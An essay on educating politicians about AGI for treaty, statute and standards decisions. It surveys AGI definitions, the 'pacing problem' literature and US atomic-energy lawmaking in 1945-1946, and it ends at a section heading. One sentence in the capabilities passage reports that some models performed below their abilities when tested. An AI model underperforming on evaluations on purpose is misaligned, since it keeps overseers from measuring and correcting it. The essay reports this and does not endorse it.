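# Educating politicians about AGI for treaty and standards decisions, while companies and armed forces move faster

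## What AGI is, and what politicians would have to decide about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed precise definition or test, so people can disagree about whether a given system is AGI, even after watching it do the same work. Several companies are trying to build it. Governments can influence AGI mainly through treaties with other states, domestic laws, and technical standards, which are specifications, usually written by expert committees, for how to build, test or document a product.

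People often claim both that politicians must understand AGI before they can decide on treaties and standards for it, and that companies and armed forces will build it before politicians are ready to decide. Neither claim implies the other. In the past, politicians may have reached workable agreements about machines they barely understood, or signed nothing despite understanding a danger well. To check both possibilities, we can look at earlier cases, especially nuclear arms control, and ask what politicians knew, when they knew it, and whether that knowledge changed their decisions.

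### Rival definitions

The closest thing to an official definition of AGI is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare and for which over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Its glossary describes AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An economist could in principle test this by listing paid tasks and comparing performance on them. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser wording "generally smarter than humans" and gives no way to measure it. More recently, heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles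 from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models with the kinds of test that psychologists use on people, in ten areas of ability worth 10% each. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero in one of the ten areas. A percentage is attractive to legislators because they can write it into a rule. But weighting the ten areas equally was a choice, and a machine may pass a test designed for people by a shortcut that no person would take.

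In *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the Millennium Project, a think tank that polls experts about the future, says an AGI must be able to edit its own code. The other definitions lack this condition. A program that did the work of every accountant and lawyer better than they do, but could not rewrite itself, might meet OpenAI's 2018 definition but would not meet this one.

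More evidence about what the systems do will not necessarily settle what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a dispute from 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics largely accepted what the model had done but denied that it amounted to general intelligence. The paper also charges that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a definition that suits their own plans. That may be true of companies, but it cannot explain why academics with nothing to sell disagree too. Part of the disagreement is about how broad a system's abilities must be and how deep. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces this distinction between breadth and depth to an earlier attempt to grade systems by "levels of AGI".

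Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, a step beyond AGI. Senator Sanders of Vermont and Representative Casar of Texas define it more broadly in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill they introduced in September 2026. They apply the word to AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks, and to AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under that wording, a ban on superintelligence is also a ban on AGI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* instead gives the definition as AI that "surpasses" human abilities across most fields, which could leave a system at human level outside the first part of the definition.

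On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order binds only federal agencies, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains, and it does not change the legal definition of AI in a 2020 act. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. Until Congress adopts one, federal officials will use "super intelligence" for software that researchers would not call AGI.

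A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Models lose that status as better ones appear, so a statute needs a more definite criterion. The Standard reports that the House version of the ban covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure that the head of a new department would adjust every year.

### Definitions in policy documents, 2019

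All these definitions of AGI measure machines against people, as policy documents already did for AI in general before chatbots became everyday products. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared such documents with the views of AI researchers. It sorted definitions by a scheme from the field's standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*. In this scheme, a definition concerns either thinking or behaviour, and measures it against either humans or an ideal, such as correct inference or success at a specified goal. The Alan Turing Institute's definition, about making computers do what takes intelligence in a human, uses the human standard, while the European Commission's, about systems that analyse their environment and act to achieve goals, uses an ideal one.

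In 2019 the team surveyed 98 researchers, then 86 in a second survey. Only 18 people in the first survey wrote a definition, and 72% of those definitions compared machines with an ideal standard. In the second survey, where respondents chose among examples, 65% preferred a definition of that kind. The team then read 40 policy documents. Of the definitions in them, 57% compared machines with people, and 15 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. By a cruder measure, the word "human" appeared in 62% of the documents' definitions and 28% of the researchers'.

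Krafft and colleagues feared that lawmakers who picture a human-like machine would overlook the systems already in use. Their example was automated licence-plate readers. Eighty percent of the researchers agreed at least somewhat that these are AI, while earlier work had found municipal employees who did not think so. The gap between the two groups is probably real, since the second survey found the same result as the first. The implications for politicians are less certain, because companies and campaign groups wrote some of the documents. The study therefore measures what politicians had to read rather than what they thought.

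The warning also reflects conditions in 2019, when comparisons with human abilities mostly described machines that did not exist. Such comparisons now describe products on sale, and they still appear in definitions of AI. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte in the House of Representatives, counts as AI a system "designed to think or act like a human", alongside clauses about learning from data.

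For AI in general, Krafft and colleagues recommended the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich states: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. This approach avoids comparing machines with people, but it does not work for AGI, because that comparison is what distinguishes AGI from AI. That makes a count of computing operations appealing, since it describes the machine without comparing it with people.

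### Treaty, statute and standard

A treaty starts with a mandate, in which states in a forum such as the United Nations General Assembly agree to hold talks and settle the subject and the rules. Many forums work by consensus, so any one state can block a decision by objecting. Diplomats then negotiate the text on instructions from their capitals, and a term like AGI would get its legal meaning at this stage. A president, minister or ambassador signs the treaty, but for most major treaties the state must also ratify it before the terms are binding. Ratification usually involves the legislature. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present have to consent. Once enough states have ratified the treaty, it enters into force, and the parties begin to verify that the others comply, using declarations, inspections and satellite images. Negotiators have to design these checks long before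 then, because a state that cannot check on its rivals has little reason to sign.

Heads of government and ministers decide whether treaty talks happen and what their diplomats may concede. Legislators usually receive a finished text, which they can accept, reject or accept with conditions, but not rewrite.

A statute needs only one state's agreement. A member introduces a bill, a committee examines it, the chamber votes, a second chamber often does the same, and the president, monarch or other head of state signs. Agencies then write the detailed rules. The Sanders and Casar bills went to committee after their introduction on 23 and 24 September 2026. They would halt advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place, so the length of the pause would depend on how fast the department could hire. According to the Office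 of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the act would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, which would have to begin with a negotiating mandate.

Politicians rarely work on the text of a technical standard, but they decide whether to give it legal force. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in Geneva, national standards bodies vote to take up a proposal, a working group drafts the standard, a committee comments and revises, the national bodies vote on the result, and ISO publishes it. This commonly takes about three years. Many of the experts work for companies that will have to follow the standard, because those companies have the knowledge needed to write it. A standard is voluntary until a statute, a regulator or a large customer requires it.

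An agreement with technology executives is a faster route but has less force. On the day of the renaming order, six executives signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord creates no statutory obligations and specifies no penalties, according to Hindustan Times.

### Why a model release or a purchase takes fewer steps

Bengio and colleagues divide AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they feed the data to a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples and rewards, and test it until they are satisfied with the results.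 They then combine the model with filters, tools and a user interface, release the product, and continue to monitor and update it. Unless a law requires otherwise, only people within one company have to approve all this. The company can also use a model internally without releasing it.

To acquire a new weapon, a defence ministry writes a requirement, asks the legislature for money, runs a competition, pays for development and tests prototypes. For a combat aircraft, this can easily take more than ten years. Buying a general-purpose model is faster because the company has already developed it. The ministry identifies a need, finds money in an existing budget, signs a contract, checks the software for security and gives its staff access. Armed forces can therefore move faster than treaty negotiators when they buy software that is already on the market, but the difference is much smaller for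 weapons that engineers have yet to build around it.

Companies also have financial reasons to move quickly. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on third parties. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues report that this cost has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, so companies have a lot to earn back. Governments face similar pressure when they regard AI as a strategic asset and suspect that other countries will not slow down.

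The developer also knows from the start what data it used, what went wrong in training and how the model performed on internal tests, and it may have an unreleased system more capable than the one it sells. A legislature has to obtain such facts, by request or by law, before it can debate them.

The "pacing problem" is legal scholars' term for the worry that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Comparing the months between AI models with the years it takes to negotiate a treaty exaggerates the problem, because a treaty does not have to be updated for each new model if its terms still fit.

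### What a politician might need to know

"Understanding AGI" can mean knowing how the systems work, what they can do now, or what could be verified under a rule. These kinds of knowledge go out of date at different rates.

The way these systems work changes slowly. The most important fact for legislators is that a model's behaviour comes from training and isn't written by hand. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Bengio and colleagues add that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. If a law required such assurances, as rules for older safety-critical industries do, no company could honestly provide them.

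Knowledge of what the systems can do now becomes outdated within months. In February 2026 the same authors wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They cite an estimate that the difficulty of the software tasks agents can manage doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, a year-old briefing would understate that difficulty by a factor of more than three. The tests behind such briefings also have faults. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests. Some models have also performed below their abilities when tested.

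A politician might learn what a rule could verify while knowing little about the latest model. The phrase "matches human cognitive performance" contains nothing an inspector could count, but a training run at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations has physical requirements that an inspector could look for. A leading chip of 2023 manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so a run of that size would occupy 10,000 such chips for about a month. That requires a building, a large supply of electricity and a traceable purchase.

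A count of training computation can still fail to identify capable models. Developers increasingly improve models after pre-training, or by letting them compute for longer during use. They can also train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues mention a case at the Chinese company DeepSeek where distillation reportedly cost about $10,000, excluding the cost of pre-training.

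Technical literacy means understanding enough about how a technology works, and what is unknown about it, to question experts and judge a proposed rule. Here, a politician would not need to do the arithmetic, but would need to know to ask what happens to a capable model that stays below the threshold.

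## How scholars have described law's delay behind technology since 1922

Scholars had described law's delay behind technology long before the phrase "pacing problem" became the title of a project and a book around 2011, but they disagreed about the cause of the delay. Teaching lawmakers should help them act sooner if they are late because they do not understand a technology, but it may make no difference if they are late because somebody would lose money or because a legislature's rules make every change difficult.

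### Ogburn and fifty years of industrial accidents

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn distinguished material culture, such as tools, machines and buildings, from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to it. He argued that in modern societies material culture usually changes first. During the "cultural lag" before the adjustment, people live under rules made for conditions that no longer exist. But he allowed that, with enough planning and prediction, people could work out the adjustment before the machine arrived.

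His main test was industrial accidents in the United States. When most people worked on farms or in small workshops, accidents were few, and the common law of negligence, built up by judges case by case, handled them fairly well. An injured person sued whoever was at fault. Then factories and railways multiplied the injuries, while judges, starting with an English case of 1837 and an American one of 1841, developed defences for employers. An employer owed nothing if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job by taking it, if the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the accident, or if a fellow worker had caused it.

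Ogburn thought that workers' compensation suited factory conditions much better, because it pays injured workers almost automatically, without a lawsuit. No American state had a general compensation law in force before 1910. Five had one by the beginning of 1912, and all but six of the 48 states had one by January 1922. Ogburn thought the lag ended in about 1915.

Ogburn found the start of the lag harder to date, because nobody had counted accidents in the mid-nineteenth century. The census showed about 3.5 million men in industry, trade and transport in 1870. He applied a death rate adapted from 1913 figures, about one per thousand workers a year, and got 3,500 deaths. Using later ratios of injuries to deaths, he added about 100,000 injuries that disabled someone for at least four weeks. He reasoned that the country already needed compensation laws even if the true rate was half that. He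 dated the need to between 1850 and 1870, which made the lag about half a century.

This estimate is weak because it borrows an accident rate, and also because somebody has to decide when the law should have changed. A mill owner in 1870 would have chosen a different date from an injured weaver. Ogburn admitted that such judgments are often matters of opinion. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how scholars received Ogburn's idea, recounts that critics attacked it as subjective. Many intellectuals kept using it anyway, because it let them take sides on social questions while appearing to measure something. Interest in it revived briefly when atomic power arrived.

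Ogburn's account of the cause is stronger. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, and he wrote that the American delay did not come from ignorance of such schemes. For about thirty of the fifty years he counted as delay, Americans had a working model to copy. He pointed to other obstacles. Most state legislatures met only every two years. Workers felt the need for the law, but representatives of the whole society had to pass it, including those of the people who would pay for it. Courts also struck down early statutes in Maryland, Montana and New York.

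One cause he gave was that people in a democracy have to become familiar with a reform before they will approve it, which takes time and a good deal of "education and propaganda". He meant familiarity with the reform itself, such as workers' compensation, rather than with how a technology like the power loom worked.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his forgotten remedy

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that even perfectly attentive lawmakers would face. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, control has become expensive and slow. The *UCLA Law Review* article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why early knowledge is limited. A young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear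 only after people have turned it into products, sold them widely and organised work and daily life around them.

Collingridge's example was the motor car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The dust was a nuisance that road builders could deal with. The commissioners could not have foreseen the larger effects on towns and the air confidently enough to restrict cars. By the time those effects were obvious, millions of people depended on driving.

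In one half of this dilemma, neither politicians nor experts know what effects a technology will have. The commissioners could have questioned every engineer in Britain without learning what cars would do to cities by 1970, because a briefing can only pass on what somebody already knows. In the other half, everyone knows enough, but the obstacle is the cost of change.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible. Since decision-makers will make mistakes about young technologies, he advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By this he meant that people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it does little damage in the meantime. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his work, including his ideas about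 keeping several technical options open, managing a technology's entrenchment, and making experts less dogmatic. He also preferred systems made of many small units to those with a few very large ones, which depend on specialised and costly infrastructure and leave less room to change course.

Under Collingridge's test, a politician would need to ask how we would find out that a decision was wrong and how hard it would be to reverse. Experience with similar technologies often provides a rough answer, even when nobody can yet predict what the new technology will do. The test also gives a reason to avoid some decisions altogether. If a single mistake could do enormous damage before anyone noticed it, a plan to monitor and correct would not make the decision easy to correct.

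A blog essay, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), treats the dilemma as a version of the pacing problem that includes a solution, which is to control technologies while they are young. According to the essay, many scholars want to do this through the precautionary principle, which it describes as holding back an innovation until its developers can prove that it will cause no harm. This fits badly with the first half of the dilemma, because if nobody can know a technology's effects early on, no developer can prove that it is harmless. Collingridge's advice about correctable decisions, by contrast, assumes that such proof is unavailable.

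### The pacing problem

In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes, an American writer on business and technology, argues that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. On this view, the gap widens no matter who the legislators are or what they understand. A 2018 essay in The Bridge, which draws on Downes, gives the example of the cost of reading a human genome, which fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in two decades. It adds that the public wants this pace, because people want what new gadgets offer even if they are often alarmed at first.

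The exponential curves, however, describe transistors and prices, and legal questions may not multiply at the same rate. Once genome sequencing is cheap, lawmakers have to decide who may see the results, but they do not have to decide again each time the price halves.

Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) examined the pacing problem at book length in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. The book came out of the "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University, which brought together lawyers, ethicists and engineers. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant argues that technology is accelerating while the legal means of overseeing it are, if anything, slowing down, which leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

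Marchant separates two faults. Legislators write laws as if circumstances will not change, and the institutions that should revise those laws are getting slower. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act illustrate the first fault. Congress tied the duties of polluted states to the existing ozone limit, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the duties no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

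His example of slow revision is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. At the time, scientists thought that carcinogens were rare and that regulators could remove them from the diet completely. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some form of cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts repeatedly held that only Congress could change the rule. Congress acted in 1996, and then only for pesticide residues. Ignorance may explain the original wording but not the delay, because regulators knew about the problem for decades while the statute stayed the same.

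The chapter gives several reasons for such delays. Legislatures tend to take up a subject after a crisis, then leave it alone for years. Sometimes members agree that a statute is outdated but cannot agree on a replacement. Agencies have to produce more and more analysis for a rule to survive in court, which administrative lawyers call ossification. Judges follow precedent, and appeals take years. More technical knowledge would remove few of these obstacles.

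In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland comes closer to blaming ignorance for the delay. He argues that no one can state suitable legal principles, or apply them to a problem, without understanding the relevant facts. This is hard to dispute as a condition for good law, but it does not show that ignorance makes law late, since a legislature that misunderstands a technology can also pass a bad law quickly.

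Marchant's evidence for the gap is weaker than his account of its causes. Much of it is specialists in nanotechnology, genetics and computing saying that the law in their field has fallen behind. Their statements show that the belief is common, but do not measure how late any law was. Marchant also concedes that delay is sometimes sensible. In 2011 he thought it was too early to regulate nanotechnology because its risks and even its definition were uncertain.

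Regulators may also wait on purpose because they lack information. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* points out that a new product may fail before it reaches many people, and that its risks become clear only once it has a real market. A regulator who waits knows this information is missing and expects to learn more by waiting than by studying the product now. Waiting is reasonable if the early harms are small, but it is a poor policy for a technology whose first serious accident could be very large.

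### Several legal problems instead of one delay

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, doubts that "lag" describes a single thing. In an early article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she notes that people who say the law cannot keep up rarely define what keeping up would mean. Most inventions require no new law. For example, killing someone with a newly designed device is still murder. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) criticises the picture of law and technology as runners in a race, which treats both as having measurable positions, and replaces it with four kinds of legal problem.

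Sometimes a technology makes new conduct possible, and government has to decide whether to ban, restrict or encourage it. Railways brought physical danger and concentrated economic power, but governments also subsidised them. Such decisions depend on values as well as facts.

In other cases a law exists but nobody is sure how it applies. When a couple in Tennessee divorced in the late 1980s, they disputed what should happen to their frozen embryos, and three courts reached different answers from the same biological facts. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the wife. The court of appeals ordered joint control. The state's supreme court then ruled that embryos were neither persons nor property, and weighed the interests of the two adults instead.

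A law can also be clear but cover too much or too little. The Americans with Disabilities Act protected people with a present impairment, but probably not a healthy person whom an employer rejected because a genetic test predicted illness. Congress dealt with this in a separate statute in 2008. The Senate had passed versions in 2003 and 2005 without a single vote against, but neither reached a vote in the House, so the delay was not due to senators failing to understand the problem.

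Finally, a rule can become obsolete because its premise is no longer true. The Delaney Clause, for example, made sense only if carcinogens were rare.

Better-informed legislators would help with some of these problems, but Bennett Moses identifies a limit to what they can know. She draws on two philosophers who wrote about the "open texture" of language. H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates, and a careful drafter could settle that in advance with a definition. Friedrich Waismann described a deeper difficulty, which is that a case nobody imagined can always arise, however careful the wording. Before in vitro fertilisation, a child's birth mother was also its genetic mother, so a law that gave custody to "the mother" needed no further definition. A legislator in 1950 could have studied all the medicine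 of the day and still seen no gap in that law.

A treaty that defined AGI would have gaps of both kinds. Technical advice could help negotiators find the first kind, such as uncertainty over whether the definition covers a system that cannot rewrite its own code. They would need a way to amend or interpret the treaty later to address the second kind. Bennett Moses similarly concludes that drafters cannot make a statute permanently fair with "technology-neutral" wording, so agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting the law.

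Crootof and Ard argue in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021) that any technology, not just a new one, can create uncertainty about how the law applies, whether it still achieves its aims, and which institution has the authority and competence to update it. Technical knowledge may do little to resolve the last of these, because two committees can understand a system equally well and still disagree about which of them should regulate it.

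### Who sets the pace

Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Critics find traces of it in the pacing problem, because talk of technology racing ahead makes its speed sound like a fact of nature. Marchant considers slowing technology down but sets the idea aside because history suggests it is highly unlikely, especially for technologies with economic or military value. His claim about incentives is reasonable, but it treats the choices of companies and armed forces as fixed and only the law as adjustable.

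Genus and Stirling object to a similar habit in European research policy. They argue that officials praise innovation in general and so accept whatever direction suits the organisations that already dominate a field, instead of starting from a social need and asking which technology would meet it. Governments have more influence over direction than the race metaphor allows, because they pay for much early research, but this funding gives them little foresight. The foreword to Marchant and colleagues' book mentions that the internet grew out of American military research projects, and uses the case to show that nobody in the 1960s could have predicted the result, which is Collingridge's point again.

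Lawmakers have also acted before a technology was ready. In 1990 California required car makers to sell zero-emission vehicles from model year 1998, although the industry did not yet know how to make them commercially. The regulators knew they might have misjudged what was feasible, so they scheduled a review every two years. The reviews led to repeated delays and changes, and gave manufacturers a reason to argue that the targets were impossible. But they also let the state correct the rule as it learned, much as Collingridge advised. Acting early can go wrong, as when American judges and juries had to rule on the safety of silicone breast implants before researchers had produced adequate data.

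When law does come late, the delay may be part of the system's design. The political scientists Callander and Krehbiel trace Congress's inertia to the Senate filibuster, which lets a minority prolong debate, and to the supermajority needed to end it. Under those rules, a bill can fail even if all 100 senators understand it. Kiesling (2025), in *The Rigidity Cycle and the Pacing Problem*, connects the slowness of agencies to the "rigidity cycle" that the political scientist Anthony Downs described in the 1960s. As an agency grows, its leaders lose sight of what their staff are doing and try to regain control by adding rules and checks, which slow the agency down. Training the staff in computer science would not remove those rules and checks.

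### Ignorance returns, and a case against hurrying

AI has strengthened the argument that law lags because lawmakers lack knowledge. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) argues that policymakers need extensive technical background to understand what generative AI can and cannot do. Most of the experts work for companies with their own interests, partly because universities cannot afford the computing power, and their knowledge quickly becomes outdated. The legislators Ogburn described had a much easier task, because they could study the German compensation law at any time and it would still be in force a year later.

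Reuel and Undheim also blame procedure, because policymakers often write a law and leave it alone for five or ten years, if they ever return to it. The two propose "adaptive governance", in which binding minimum standards reflect current knowledge and regulators keep revising them as they learn. They acknowledge that this could leave companies unsure of the rules, and that industry could capture the regulators. Their own diagnosis makes capture a serious worry, because if companies hold the knowledge, regulators who revise the rules more often will have to ask them for help more often.

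*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, rejects the premise that law needs to catch up with technology. It argues that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws protect established companies, discourage experiments and replace long-standing principles with brittle special rules. It recommends relying instead on the general tools of the common law, which courts already have. If, as the article suggests, fear usually leads politicians to legislate too soon, technical education might be useful for calming them, though people rarely give that reason for it.

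The argument is strongest against statutes aimed at one product, which can age as badly as the Delaney Clause did. But Ogburn's example of industrial accidents fits it poorly. The common law of negligence already existed when factories arrived, and judges adapted it, at first largely to the advantage of employers. Even after some states had amended employers' legal defences, many injured workers and bereaved families received nothing. In one New York study of 902 accidents, 44% of the victims got no compensation, not even their medical expenses. The common law also operates within a country, so a court can order a company to pay for harming a customer but cannot settle what two rival governments may build, which is the part of the AGI problem that would need a treaty.

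## Atomic scientists teach Washington, 1945 to 1949

In the autumn of 1945, the United States Congress began writing a law on a technology that almost none of its members had heard of before the bombing of Hiroshima that August, and the American government was preparing to propose a treaty on it. Some of the physicists who had built the bomb went to Washington to teach the people who would decide both matters. Congress passed the law within a year, but the treaty talks failed even though scientists on both sides understood the physics.

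### The scientists' movement

The Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, employed scientists at several sites, chiefly Chicago, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Los Alamos in New Mexico. After the war they formed associations at the sites, and late in 1945 the associations joined together as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the federation's Washington headquarters as a small office with one secretary. Physicists took time away from their laboratories to visit senators, brief reporters and speak to civic groups. The League of Women Voters and the Farm Bureau backed them. Helen Gahagan Douglas, a Democratic congresswoman from California, said that the American people "must know more before their representatives act".

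In *A peril and a hope* (1965), the historian Alice Kimball Smith gives the scientists' main points: the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, no effective defence against it existed, and a nuclear arms race would probably destroy civilisation. Little of this was physics, so a senator could accept all of it without knowing what a neutron was. But he had to trust the scientists, because the evidence was technical and partly secret.

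The president's advisers had heard much of the scientists' case months before the public campaign. In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, led a secret committee that consulted several leaders of the bomb project, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the House of Representatives, traces to that committee most of the principles on atomic energy that President Truman announced in October, including the points about monopoly and defence. The public campaign therefore probably did little to form Truman's view. It mattered more in Congress, where few members had known about the bomb project.

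The campaign also had an official textbook, a report by the physicist Henry Smyth that the government published in August 1945. It explained the basic science of the bomb and left out anything likely to help a rival build one. Officials wanted to prevent wild speculation, and Wu adds that they also hoped the report would reduce pressure from the scientists to release everything else.

### From the May–Johnson bill to the Atomic Energy Act

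War Department lawyers had already drafted a bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. It would have given sweeping powers over nuclear research to a part-time commission that could include military officers. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the bill's penalties for security breaches as up to ten years in prison and $10,000 in fines. May's committee held a hearing on 9 October. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run wartime science, testified in support of the bill, as did General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project.

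Many scientists at the sites objected. They feared that the secrecy rules would stop them from discussing ordinary research, and, as TIME reported, they thought the bill reflected the Army's attitude that the atom was primarily a weapon. A succession of them took these objections to congressional committees and the press. But the experts disagreed among themselves, and Oppenheimer at first endorsed the bill because he wanted a law quickly. The bill stalled and Truman withdrew his support. The scientists deserve much but not all of the credit, since Budget Bureau officials had also warned Truman that the president would have too little control over the commission.

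The Senate had meanwhile set up a Special Committee on Atomic Energy under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut. The physicist Edward Condon became its scientific adviser and taught the senators some elementary nuclear physics. They toured Oak Ridge and heard weeks of testimony, much of it on the science. The Army would not give them its secret production figures, so they learned how a bomb worked in principle but not how many bombs the country had.

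After five months, according to TIME's *All Over Again*, the senators agreed on one point, that the United States should keep the secret, "even though scientists insisted there was no secret to guard". The scientists, who were best placed to know, had told the senators this repeatedly. They meant that physicists everywhere knew the basic principles and that a determined country could work out the engineering for itself.

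News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada made senators more cautious early in 1946. In March the Senate committee adopted an amendment from Senator Arthur Vandenberg that would have let a military board review much of the proposed atomic energy commission's work. The scientists and their allies got many people to write letters in protest, and Vandenberg accepted a narrower version. The House passed its bill by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946.

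The Act gave control to a full-time civilian commission, with a military committee to advise it on weapons. The government would own all fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Congress also provided that a future international agreement on atomic energy would override any conflicting part of the Act. These provisions were close to what the scientists' movement had wanted.

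The Act's secrecy rules created a category of "restricted data", and a person who passed such data on in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also stopped exchanges with other countries, including Britain, about industrial uses until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to collaborate on atomic energy during the war and after it, and Wu explains that the Act made it illegal to honour those agreements as the British understood them. While the senators were taking lessons on neutrons, the executive withheld the agreements from them, though the agreements bore directly on their bill. Leading members of Congress did not learn of them until 1947.

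Voters were no easier to persuade. A 1948 State Department publication quoted by Wu found that the word "secret" still set off an almost automatic reaction after more than two years of explanation. Support for international control was lower when poll questions mentioned "bomb secrets".

### Oppenheimer's physics lessons

In November and December 1945 the United States agreed, first with Britain and Canada and then with the Soviet Union, that a United Nations commission should propose ways to control atomic energy. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee chose five consultants to work out a plan. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, a lawyer who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The others were Oppenheimer, telephone executive Chester Barnard, and two technical managers,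 Harry Winne of General Electric and Charles Thomas of Monsanto.

Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them, and he began by teaching the rest. He also gave evening lectures to Acheson and another committee member, John McCloy, drawing the particles as small figures on a blackboard. Acheson recalled that Oppenheimer gave up in mock despair because his two pupils seemed to believe neutrons were little men.

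The consultants worked almost full time for more than seven weeks, with unlimited access to secret information. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, explains the physics in simplified form because the consultants thought any system of control would depend on it.

Large amounts of nuclear energy come only from the lightest and the heaviest atoms. Light nuclei release energy when they fuse, as they do in the sun, but this takes temperatures of many millions of degrees, which the consultants thought nobody could maintain on earth in the foreseeable future. Some very heavy nuclei release energy and more neutrons when a neutron splits them. Those neutrons can split other nuclei, and under the right conditions this chain reaction sustains itself. Uranium is the only substance found in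 nature in any quantity that can sustain such a reaction. Thorium, which is slightly more abundant, can yield an explosive material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process.

So whoever controlled uranium controlled the bomb. This gave the consultants an answer to people who thought the science was changing too fast for any rule to last. A bill then before Congress implied that too little was known for firm political action, and one high official reportedly expected atomic energy from clay before long. The consultants agreed that discoveries would continue but doubted that any would remove the need for uranium within the next decade or two. A politician who understood uranium's role could write a rule without following every advance in the laboratory.

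In 1952, six years after the consultants had set fusion aside, the United States exploded a fusion device. The device needed a fission bomb to set it off, so a system that controlled uranium would still have covered it.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

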